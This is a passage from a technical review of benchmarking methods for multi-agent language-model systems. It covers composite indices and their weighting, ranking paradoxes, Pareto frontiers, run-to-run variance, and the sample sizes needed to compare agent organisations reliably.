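Other methods only reduce the problem or make it worse. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how agents behave in games where their interests partly conflict, replaces the minimum and maximum with quantiles, so one extreme result has less influence, but the scores still depend on which results are in the set. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates 158 benchmarks for language models, takes the extremes from the whole set and gives more weight to measures whose normalised values vary more. Under such a scheme, a new entrant can change the weights as well as the scales. Wide variation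 also doesn't make a measure important. For example, organisations may differ greatly in how many messages they send, even if no user cares about that number.

### Dochkina's Balance Index

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of coordinating language model agents in more than 25,000 runs, with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic and had four levels of difficulty, from reviewing the security of a software interface to resolving a conflict between a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance director. The study covers eight protocols and reports four of them in detail:

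- Under Coordinator, one agent analyses the task and assigns roles to the others, which then work in parallel.
- Under Sequential, the agents work in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, chooses its own role and may decide not to contribute.
- Under Broadcast, all the agents first announce the roles they intend to take and then make their final decisions.
- Under Shared, the agents see which roles everyone took on earlier tasks, and then all decide at the same time.

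A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Quality is the sum of these ratings divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1.

Dochkina concludes that agents do best with a fixed order and a free choice of role. In a pilot with eight agents on GPT-4.1 mini, Sequential scored 13% higher than Coordinator and 44% higher than Shared. In a later test with 16 agents, it beat Coordinator by 14% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.875 against 0.767) and by about 12% on both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. In a separate test, agents on Claude did slightly better with chosen roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), but agents on GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Increasing the number of agents from 64 to 256 did not significantly change quality but multiplied the cost by 4.6. That test used only the easiest tasks, on which quality was already about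 0.96, leaving little room for improvement.

The evidence for a fixed order is stronger than the evidence for free roles. Unlike Coordinator's workers, Sequential agents choose their roles and read each other's finished work. A group that works in sequence with assigned roles would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one. Dochkina attributes the result to the finished work, which gives each agent facts instead of plans or intentions.

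To combine quality with other measures, Dochkina defines a Balance Index:

B = 0.25Q + 0.20M + 0.20T + 0.20C + 0.15R

Q is quality, M is mission relevance (the judge's rating of how far the work serves the organisation's mission), T is execution time, C is the number of tokens used, and R is risk, which covers errors and compliance failures. All five are normalised. The pilot gave these results:

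| Protocol | Quality | Balance Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.510 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.478 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | 0.363 |
| Shared | 0.503 | 0.369 |

Sequential's lead over Coordinator shrinks from 13% on quality to 7% on the index. Broadcast ranks just above Shared on quality but below it on the index, possibly because Broadcast calls the model twice for each agent and Shared only once. Their quality scores differ by only 0.007, equivalent to the judge giving Broadcast one extra point on one of the four ratings in one of every nine runs.

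The smaller lead could mean that Sequential uses more time or tokens to achieve its quality, or it could result from how the measures were normalised. Dochkina says that they were normalised but not how. The two protocols differ by 0.032 on the index. The next table shows how much of this difference quality would account for under three possible normalisation methods, and how much remains for the other four measures together.

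| Treatment of quality | Due to quality | Due to the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | +0.021 | +0.011 |
| Possible range of 0.25 to 1 stretched to 0 to 1 | +0.028 | +0.004 |
| Min-max over the four protocols | +0.095 | −0.063 |

The other measures slightly favour Sequential under the first two methods but count heavily against it under the third. A penalty for time would be unsurprising, since Sequential agents must wait for one another and Dochkina lists this delay as a limitation. But readers cannot confirm such a penalty from the index without the normalisation method or the five separate values.

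Quality and mission relevance also overlap. The same judge rates both, and a solution that scores well on one will often score well on the other. When they rise and fall together, they act like one measure with a weight of 45%. To account for such overlap, the OECD recommends checking the correlations between indicators before settling the weights.

### Dividing by cost

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, ranks organisations by their collective efficiency:

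CE = (Q × P) / (1 + λ × Cost)

Q is quality on a scale of 0 to 100, P is the probability of success and λ sets how heavily cost is penalised. Cost includes computation, checking, management and what Liu calls contextual transaction cost, the cost of keeping information usable as it moves between agents. This last cost rises with handoffs, lossy summaries and gradual changes of meaning. Liu made the formula stricter than a measure of quality because a slightly better output may be worth less if it is slow to produce or hard to audit.

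Liu ran four organisations on software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and literature synthesis. The adaptive organisation chose its structure according to the task. These are the averages for three commercial models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), with 12 runs for each organisation:

| Organisation | Quality | Success | Contextual cost | Collective efficiency |
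|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.04 | 100% | 0.93 | 81.44 |
| Pipeline | 89.04 | 83% | 8.57 | 39.94 |
| Blackboard | 94.06 | 100% | 9.79 | 45.11 |
| Adaptive | 92.61 | 100% | 6.99 | 53.57 |

The blackboard team had the highest quality, but its index was little more than half the single agent's. The averages show roughly how large the penalty was, even without the value of λ. Every single-agent run succeeded, so its denominator was about 92.04/81.44 = 1.130, which makes λ × Cost about 0.130. For the blackboard team, the denominator was 94.06/45.11 = 2.085, and λ × Cost was about 1.085. If f is the fraction of the penalty that remains, the two organisations tie when

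94.06 / (1 + 1.085f) = 92.04 / (1 + 0.130f),

which gives f = 0.023. The blackboard team would come first only if the penalty fell to about 2% of its size. This is an estimate, because an average of ratios is not quite the same as a ratio of averages.

The ranking is therefore robust to a smaller λ, which could be reduced by a factor of 40 without changing the winner. But quality could hardly have affected the result. Even with a perfect score of 100 in every run, the blackboard team would have reached only 100/2.085 = 48. The tasks were so easy for the single agent that a team could not improve quality enough to offset its cost.

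Quality had more room to vary with two open models, Qwen2 7B and Mistral. The single agent had the lowest quality of the four organisations (68.60) and succeeded in four of eight runs, while each of the teams succeeded in five. It still had the highest collective efficiency, 40.98 against 32.42 for the adaptive team. A difference of one success could easily be luck, but if it were real, a user who loses a lot from each failure might reasonably prefer the adaptive team despite its lower index.

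Teams did better under the same formula in Liu's simulation of 8,000 synthetic tasks, where the blackboard form scored 20.41 and the single agent 12.80. Their success rates were 59% and 39%. These figures come from Liu's assumptions about each form, so they show how a large difference in success affects the score but are weak evidence about real agents.

Other ways of dividing by cost can give different rankings. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ST-Bench*, tested five methods that automatically design a team for a type of task. The tasks came from published Earth science studies, and the single agent that served as the baseline had only one turn. All the systems ran on GPT-5. Efficiency was defined as the gain in score over the single agent, divided by the extra time:

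η = (S − S_0) / max(ρ − 1, 0.1)

S is the system's score out of 100, S_0 is the single agent's score, and ρ is the system's time relative to the single agent's. The lower bound of 0.1 keeps the result from becoming very large when the two times are nearly equal. The table compares this formula with dividing S by ρ, for the best configuration of two of the methods.

| System | Score | Relative time | Score ÷ relative time | Gain per unit of extra time |
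|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 11.0 | 1 | 11.0 | 0 |
| W4S | 29.4 | 1.85 | 15.9 | 21.6 |
| GPTSwarm | 32.0 | about 4.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |

GPTSwarm has the highest score, but W4S is the most efficient by either formula. The single agent ranks above GPTSwarm when the whole score is divided by time, but below it when only the gain over the single agent is divided by time. Under the second formula, the single agent scores zero because it is the baseline, and any system that improves on it scores above zero.

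Dividing a gain by the extra time it took can also rank a small gain above a much larger one. A method that gained one point with 5% more time would score 1/0.1 = 10 and beat GPTSwarm, which gained 21 points. When two systems fall below the baseline by the same amount, the formula can rank the slower one higher. A loss of 3 points scores −3 at twice the baseline's time but −1 at four times. This can arise in practice, since one of the ten configurations that Cheng and colleagues tested scored below the baseline.

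### Choosing and testing weights

Equal weights are the usual starting point. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance and recovery of robot systems, has 22 adjustable weights and sets them equal within each group as a neutral default. However, equal weights give a property more influence on the index when the list includes several measures of it. If a designer records resource use as tokens, dollars and calls, and quality as a single score, resource use gets three times the weight of quality.

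Another approach lets each organisation use the weights that suit it best. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) applies this method, known as Benefit of the Doubt, to how efficiently companies use tokens, and compares the results with equal weights. The index of organisation o is

CI_o = the maximum of Σ w_i x_io, subject to Σ w_i x_ij ≤ 1 for every organisation j,

where x_io is organisation o's score on measure i, and no weight w_i may be negative. The condition prevents any organisation from scoring above 1 under the weights that o has chosen. Suppose A scores 0.9 on quality and 0.2 on cheapness, B scores 0.5 and 0.8, and C scores 0.5 and 0.4. A reaches 1 by putting all its weight on quality, and B by putting all of it on cheapness. C cannot get above 0.74 with any permitted weights.

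A low score under this method is strong evidence of weakness, because it can't be attributed to the choice of weights. A high score is much weaker evidence of strength, because an organisation that is best on one trivial measure can score 1 by giving the other measures no weight. Designers therefore need to set limits on the weights. In the example, the method also fails to separate A from B, the choice a buyer would most want help with.

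However the weights are chosen, a weight-sensitivity analysis shows how much the ranking depends on them. The designer recalculates the index with other weights and notes which organisations change places. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests models as operators of online shops, gives business results a weight of 0.7, reliability 0.2 and continuity 0.1. The first four places and the last stayed the same when the weights became 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and also when only business results counted. GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability counted for more, turning Gemini's lead of 0.014 into a deficit of 0.011. The index is a weighted sum, so interpolating between these two values shows that the models tie when about 0.11 of the weight has moved from business results to reliability.

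*EmbodiedGovBench* recommends testing at least three sets of weights and flagging every reversal. Three sets can't cover 22 weights, and a designer may pick three that agree. Calculating the weights at which the order changes is more informative. In the company's example, both organisations passed an average of 75% of the checks over the two tasks, so the weight on quality does not affect their order. The pipeline is ahead by 0.35 on the normalised token measure, and the centralised team is ahead by 0.075 on time. The pipeline therefore stays first unless time counts more than 4.7 times as much as tokens. A manager can judge whether it should without deciding whether quality deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.5.

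A ranking that stays the same under different weights can still depend on other choices. *CogArena* (2026) tests models with interactive experiments from psychology. Four sets of weights produced the same order when the average covered all sessions, but one Qwen3 model's score rose from 26.4 to 48.3 when the average covered only the sessions in which its behaviour was measurable. The OECD recommends varying the normalisation method, the treatment of missing data and the list of indicators as well as the weights.

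### Combining rankings instead of scores

A designer who doesn't trust the exchange rates could discard the values and keep only the order on each measure. Each measure then acts as a voter, and the organisations are the candidates. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined what happens when benchmarks do this. They used published results for language models on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, with accuracy, response time and answer length as three of the measures. On the logic exam, three models had these results, with shorter times and answers counting as better:

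| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of three measures and found a cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles are therefore easy to find by searching, but a typical choice of models and measures may not contain one.

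Averaging each model's rank across the measures always gives an order, but adding a model can change the order of those already ranked. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on the history exam and then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude lost a place on speed but GPT-3.5 did not. This moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude in the overall ranking. The team found such reversals in 44 subjects.

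A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 explains why a better voting rule will not solve this. With at least three candidates and two voters, no rule can always produce a complete and consistent ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- No single voter always determines the result.
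- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B, and not on any third candidate.

Majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking in the logic exam, and average ranks break the last condition in the history exam.

Gordienko and colleagues argue that benchmarks can often do without the first condition, because measures do not produce every possible combination of rankings. In one favourable pattern, called single-peaked, the organisations can be lined up so that every measure has one best point and gets steadily worse on both sides of it. Majority voting then produces a consistent ranking. For example, if organisations are lined up from the least communication to the most, cost might be best at one end and quality somewhere in the middle. In the MMLU data, 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%) had this pattern in all 57 subjects, so a designer would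 have to check for it.

A weighted sum with fixed scales avoids the problem in another way, by using the size of each difference, whereas Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. The sum always gives a consistent order, and adding a third organisation cannot reverse the order of the first two. However, somebody has to declare how many dollars a point of quality is worth. With min-max normalisation over the entrants, a third organisation can reverse the order, as the example with organisation C showed.

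### Pareto frontiers

Some organisations can be compared without weighting the measures. One organisation dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The organisations that no other organisation dominates form the Pareto frontier, and any sensible set of weights will put one of them first.

In Liu's runs with commercial models, the single agent dominates the pipeline, with higher quality, more successes and a lower contextual cost. The pipeline is therefore a poor choice for those tasks whatever the value of λ. The other three organisations are on the frontier, because among them higher quality always comes with a higher contextual cost. The frontier, like a ranking, depends on the model. With the open models, the pipeline replaces the blackboard team on the frontier and has the highest quality of the four organisations.

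A frontier can also include good compromises that no weighted sum can select. Liu's adaptive organisation is an example if quality and contextual cost are the only measures. Its quality is 0.57 points higher than the single agent's, but its contextual cost is 6.06 higher, so it beats the single agent only if the weighted sum subtracts less than 0.09 points per unit of cost. The blackboard team's quality is 1.45 points higher than the adaptive organisation's, and its contextual cost is 2.80 higher, so the adaptive organisation beats it only if this penalty is above 0.52. No penalty satisfies both conditions. Yet a buyer who wants the highest quality within a hard limit of 8 on contextual cost would choose the adaptive organisation.

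A frontier may exclude very few organisations, because the more measures there are, the more likely each organisation is to be best at something. On the fifteen measures in DESBench, all four factory organisations running on GPT-5.4 and LangGraph are on the frontier, including the holonic one, which finished fewer than three of its ten jobs. A minimum requirement for completed work would remove the holonic organisation. Small random differences can also decide which organisations are on the frontier, so a plot should show the uncertainty around each point.

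Cheng and colleagues plot score against relative time, so the single agent, W4S and GPTSwarm all remain options. The plot shows that GPTSwarm scores 2.6 points more than W4S but takes more than twice as long. Combining score and time into one index would hide this difference.

### The case for and against a single number

Wang and colleagues did not combine DESBench's fifteen measures, and they found that no form of organisation outperformed the others on every dimension. They warned against single-metric comparisons. This is a reason not to rely on one raw measure, such as makespan, but a composite that included completed jobs could have penalised the holonic form for its unfinished work.

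The results also support a broader objection to composites. If no organisation dominates, which one a formula puts first depends on its exchange rates between measures, and experimental data cannot show that those rates are correct. A factory that pays heavily for late deliveries and one that pays heavily for energy could rank the same four organisations differently without either being wrong.

A factory can run under only one of the four organisations at a time, so somebody still has to choose. A manager who chooses after reading fifteen columns of results also trades energy against lateness, but doesn't write down the rate. Declared weights let colleagues object to a specific number. Cheng and colleagues take a middle position. They prefer GPTSwarm for the highest possible score and W4S for improvement per unit of extra computation, and they say that any claim that teams are superior depends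 on which of these a user needs.

The reply is convincing for a particular user but less so for a public leaderboard, whose readers differ in their costs and tolerance for failure. The OECD compares composite indicators to mathematical models, which depend more on the modeller's skill than on universal rules, and says that they are justified by their fitness for the intended purpose. Whoever publishes an index of agent organisations should therefore name its intended user. If a benchmark serves several kinds of user, its maintainers can publish an index for each, along with the unnormalised average of every component measure. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can then calculate a different ranking without running the agents again.

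## Whether the comparison gives the same answer twice

Rerunning the same agents can change a ranking even if the weights stay the same. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows this with a team of agents that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases. Its developers removed one agent at a time and measured how often the team put the correct disease first for 624 patients. The removed agents all worked after the one that ranks the diseases, so removing them could not affect the order of the diseases. Yet the score moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, because every rerun also called the ranking agent again. If the largest change had been attributed to the removal, it would have meant that the agent writing the explanations was making the diagnoses worse.

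Differences between organisations are often no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In one comparison, *PACE* tested equivalent configurations on 100 customer service tasks and found a 10-point difference with one random seed and none with another. Pooling the two seeds gave a difference of 5 points, with an interval from −2 to +12.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, which should make runs identical, but they still vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models, each in two agent programs and at two temperatures, running every configuration ten times on the 500 tasks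 of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the ten scores was still 1.0 to 1.8 points.

The remaining variation comes partly from rounding. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. Other customers' traffic can therefore shift a model's probabilities slightly, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model produces.

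Teams add variation through timing. When two workers finish at about the same moment, the coordinator may read either report first, and the order can affect its next instruction. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that the structure of a run could stay the same while its timing varied, with substantial differences in performance and reliability. Rate limits can have a similar effect. A team that sends four requests at once reaches a provider's limit sooner than a single agent does, and its program then has to wait, retry or give up. Kim and colleagues rotated between several access keys for each provider to cope with this. Organisations that make more calls are also more exposed to faults outside the model. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) makes this point about agents that use websites, where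 each extra call is another chance to reach a page in a bad state.

The defaults of an agent framework can matter more than all of this. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests at the recommended temperatures, the model Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one agent program and 34.9% in the other. Its lead over another model, DeepSWE, was 32 points in the first program and half a point in the second. Temperature is another default that people forget to report. DeepSWE solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. The same program will favour the same model every time, so defaults do not add random noise, but they do explain why a second laboratory can follow a published description and get a different ranking.

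Judge models vary too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separated this variation from that of the agents by having its judge grade the same stored runs three times. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 points for one model and 0.79 for another, compared with 1.21 and 0.70 when the agents were also rerun. The models' ranking stayed the same in every repeat, so a benchmark's ranking can be stable when the gaps between its entrants are wide enough.

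### How one early difference spreads

Once two runs differ by one token, each generates the rest of its output from a different text. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Setting the temperature to zero only delayed the divergence. For DeepSWE, it moved the median position of the first difference from token 5 to token 56.

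One of their examples is a bug in Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

In a team, the altered text also reaches other agents. If a coordinator's first message splits the work differently, every worker starts from a different assignment, and no later vote among the workers will restore the original plan. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) studies committees of models that share one transcript, where every later speaker reads any changed token. A token is most likely to change where the two leading candidates have nearly equal scores.

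Making the software fully deterministic removes differences between exact reruns, but not the sensitivity to small changes in the input. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) tested groups of models on a service that returned identical results for identical inputs, and small prompt changes that kept the meaning still led to different decisions. A deterministic benchmark would therefore give the same ranking on every exact rerun, but might give another after a harmless rewording. Deterministic serving is useful for finding bugs and checking published results, but evaluators still need to vary the seeds or the wording to learn how stable a ranking is.

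Many differences between runs have no effect on the outcome. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests, and this variation had no significant relation to success. Longer and more open tasks give runs more room to diverge. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents work with business software, the same model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

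### Whether teams vary more than single agents

It seems natural that several agents would add up to more randomness than one, but the evidence is mixed. *MAS-ZERO* (2025) reports the standard deviation over three repeats for many methods on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
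| One chain of reasoning | 1.97 | 1.96 | 0.00 |
| Vote over several chains | 3.40 | 5.20 | 1.96 |
| Debate | 7.08 | 7.08 | 5.20 |
| ReConcile (round-table discussion) | 1.97 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| AFlow (automatically designed workflow) | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.00 |

Debate varied most with all three models, while ReConcile and AFlow varied about as little as a single chain. A value of 1.96 means that one repeat differed from the other two by a single question. Three repeats also give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it, so the result for debate is persuasive only because it held for all three models.

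In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a hierarchical system's scores had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.2 points over three passes through 100 tasks. The standard deviations for Bjarnason and colleagues' single agents were 0.7 to 1.8 points over 500 tasks. With a fifth as many tasks, the standard deviation should be about √5 times as large, so the single agents' figures correspond to about 1.6 to 4.0 points over 100 tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that the hierarchy was no less stable than the single agents.

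Communication can even reduce variation. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) put pairs of agents in strategic situations at temperature zero. Two of the models behaved inconsistently across repeats when the agents could not exchange messages, and identically when they could. A plausible explanation is that sending a message commits an agent to a plan, whereas a message in a debate may reopen a settled question. A benchmark should therefore measure each organisation's variation separately rather than assume one figure for all.

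### Measures of repeated success

Users may care about variation between runs as well as the average. Suppose organisation A has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while organisation B always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others. A has the higher average. But if a customer sends each task five times, A gets all five right on only about 17% of tasks, compared with 60% for B.

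Two measures capture this difference. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. If an organisation solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. With six successes in ten runs, pass@2 is 1 − 6/45 = 0.87 and pass^2 is 15/45 = 0.33. The published figures show how far the two can diverge. DeepSWE in one of the programs solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Pass@k suits users who can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running tests, and can afford to retry. Pass^k suits those who have to rely on every attempt.

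Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency apart from success. They ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and calculated the average of

(2p − 1)²

over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, and one with three successes scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. An organisation that always fails is perfectly consistent by this formula, so it cannot replace a success rate. The number of repeats also affects it. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.5 with two, so scores are comparable only when the number of repeats is the same.

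### How many tasks and runs are enough

The standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent tasks is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 20 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/20) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 22 points either way. Kim and colleagues' two 20-task benchmarks allow 72 comparisons between a team and a single agent using the same model, and the two 95% intervals overlap in all of them. No individual result here would justify choosing a team, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two organisations are equal.

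Detecting a small difference takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

independent runs for each organisation. For a difference of 5 points around a success rate of 50%, n is about 1,570. Halving the difference to 2.5 points quadruples the number.

Pairing the organisations on the same tasks reduces the number. If q is the share of tasks on which their outcomes differ, the requirement becomes

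n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d².

If the outcomes differ on 20% of tasks, about 620 tasks are enough to detect the same 5 points, and if they differ on 10%, about 310 are enough. Randomness limits how small this share, q, can be. The spread of DeepSWE's ten scores in one program suggests that two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 22% of the tasks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran nine configurations three times each on 65 tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 23% and 51% of tasks received both zero and positive scores across the three runs, and single runs could reverse the ranking. Taking the best of three runs for each task would have raised the average score from 34.8 to 53.7, so an organisation that reports its best runs cannot be compared with one that reports an average.

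Repeating tasks helps, but a repeat is not a new task. If an organisation attempts T tasks K times each, the variance of its average is

B/T + W/(TK),

where B measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks and W how much the outcome of one task varies between runs. More repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose the average success rate is 50% and the variance divides equally between the two sources, roughly as it does for DeepSWE. Ten runs on each of 20 tasks give 200 results. Treating them as independent would put the standard error at 3.5 points, but the correct figure is 8.3. An evaluator who can afford 200 runs would do better to run 200 tasks once, if that many suitable tasks exist.

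Repeats are more valuable when the conclusion is only about the tasks in the suite. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine complete passes through the 500 tasks per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These passes can show whether an agent would keep its lead on the same 500 tasks, but not whether it would lead on 500 others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests analysing the components of the variance, which can show whether an agent that seems better merely suits particular tasks.

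### An interval for a rank

A leaderboard that prints "1st" and "2nd" hides all this uncertainty. One way to show it is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new suite by resampling the old one:

1. Draw as many tasks as the suite contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every drawn task, keep the results of all organisations together, including all repeats.
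3. Recalculate the whole index, including any normalisation, and rank the organisations.
4. Do this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each organisation's ranks.

Keeping the results from each task together preserves the benefit of pairing and avoids counting repeats as independent tasks. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) applies the same principle by averaging three related test episodes into one value before calculating an interval.

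Suppose A solves 12 of 20 tasks and B solves 10, with five tasks solved only by A and three only by B. A scores higher in about 70% of resamples of the tasks, B scores higher in about 19%, and they tie in the rest. The 95% interval for A's rank therefore includes both first and second place, and the leaderboard should show them as tied.

The bootstrap understates the uncertainty when an organisation solves all ten of its tasks, because every resample also contains ten successes and the interval shrinks to a single point. An organisation with a true success rate of 74% would still solve ten out of ten about 5% of the time. The bootstrap can also give misleading rank intervals when several organisations are almost equal. A more cautious method is to calculate an interval for the difference between every pair of organisations, adjusted for the number of pairs. An organisation's best possible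 rank is then one more than the number of rivals clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of organisations minus the number clearly behind it.

### The repeated ablations in IMACS

*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* includes an experiment that measures its own noise. The paper's system, IMACS, separates the team, the way its members coordinate, and the algorithm that merges their work, such as voting or debate. Each can be changed independently. The label "Accountable" marks the agent responsible for the result, and the researchers could move it from the team's Chair to its Critic, or remove it, without changing anything else.

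Voting and debate never use this label, so the three versions of the team follow the same procedure under those algorithms, and any difference between them is noise. Mixture-of-Agents, in which one agent combines the others' proposals, always gives that job to the Chair, so its versions should not differ either. Only Blender, which ranks the proposals and then fuses them, lets the accountable agent write the final answer. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over three repeats with ten questions each. Voting and debate were tested on school mathematics problems, and Mixture-of-Agents and Blender on HotpotQA.

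| Accountable agent | Voting | Debate | Mixture-of-Agents | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.60 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| Critic | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.07 | 0.42 ± 0.02 |
| Nobody | 0.60 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.06 |

For voting and debate, the averages agree within 0.04, but in a single repeat the gap between the best and worst version was typically 0.17. The software ignored the label that distinguished the versions, so anyone who ran the experiment only once could have mistaken this gap for an effect of the label.

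The researchers apply this yardstick to Blender but not to their comparison of whole teams. They ran three teams once each on the mathematics problems: one based on the management theorist Meredith Belbin's team roles, a loosely structured "adhocracy", and one modelled on the ministries of Tang-dynasty China. In that order, the teams scored 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50 with voting, and 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90 with debate. The researchers call these gaps of up to 0.20 direct evidence that the organisation matters, but the gaps are barely larger than those between identical teams. Elsewhere, they report a score of 0.90 rather than 0.80 for the Belbin team with debate on the same benchmark, which would have tied it for first place.

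The result for Blender is stronger. The Critic version beat the Chair version in every repeat, by an average of 0.08 in one set of three repeats and 0.14 in the other. If the two versions were equally good, all six repeats would favour the same one only about 3% of the time. However, the smaller effect is no larger than the spread among the Mixture-of-Agents averages, which range from 0.30 to 0.38 even though the same agent always wrote the answer. The Chair and the Critic also used different models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek, so moving the label changed which model wrote the answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about accountability itself, and the paper attributes the effect to the change of model.

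The researchers then guessed that Blender would do best when the stronger model wrote the final answer, and tested this on three datasets. The guess was right on one dataset in the first repeat, on all three in the second and on one in the third. If they had run only the second repeat, they would have reported a perfect confirmation. One of the datasets, a set of programming problems called HumanEval, could not test the guess because every version scored 1.00 every time. With ten questions per cell, all the algorithms they ran on HumanEval and on AgentsNet, a test of coordination in networks, scored 1.00, and only speed distinguished them.

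The paper also reports that the label's better and worse positions swap when models from other families fill the roles. More repeats with the original models would never reveal this, because it comes from a consistent difference between models, not from noise.

### Models and judges that change between experiments

Repeating a run on the same afternoon cannot detect changes over the following months, such as a provider withdrawing a model or updating it without changing its name. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, before Kim and colleagues had run it on their last two benchmarks. They write that eight models remained, but their results for those benchmarks list nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, which was not in the original set. Excluding Gemini 3 Flash lowers the single agent's average success rate on SWE-bench from 52.2% to 48.8%. A difference in results between the early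 and late benchmarks can therefore come from the models as well as from the tasks.

Adding those benchmarks also weakened several of the study's general conclusions. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts success from properties of the task, the model and the organisation. They fitted it first to 180 configurations on four benchmarks, then to 260 on six. The last column accounts for dependence between configurations on the same benchmark.

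| Effect on success | Four benchmarks | Six benchmarks | p with grouping by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency combined with number of tools | −0.267 (p < 0.001) | −0.096 (p = 0.002) | 0.205 |
| Single-agent success combined with number of agents | −0.404 (p < 0.001) | −0.236 (p = 0.004) | 0.105 |

The share of variance that the regression explained on held-out data fell from 52% to 37%. Kim and colleagues call the second effect, that teams help less when a single agent already does well, their most robust finding, because single-agent success remained significant after the correction (p = 0.004). But that p-value is for a different term, which reflects that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The term for the diminishing benefit of extra agents was no longer significant.

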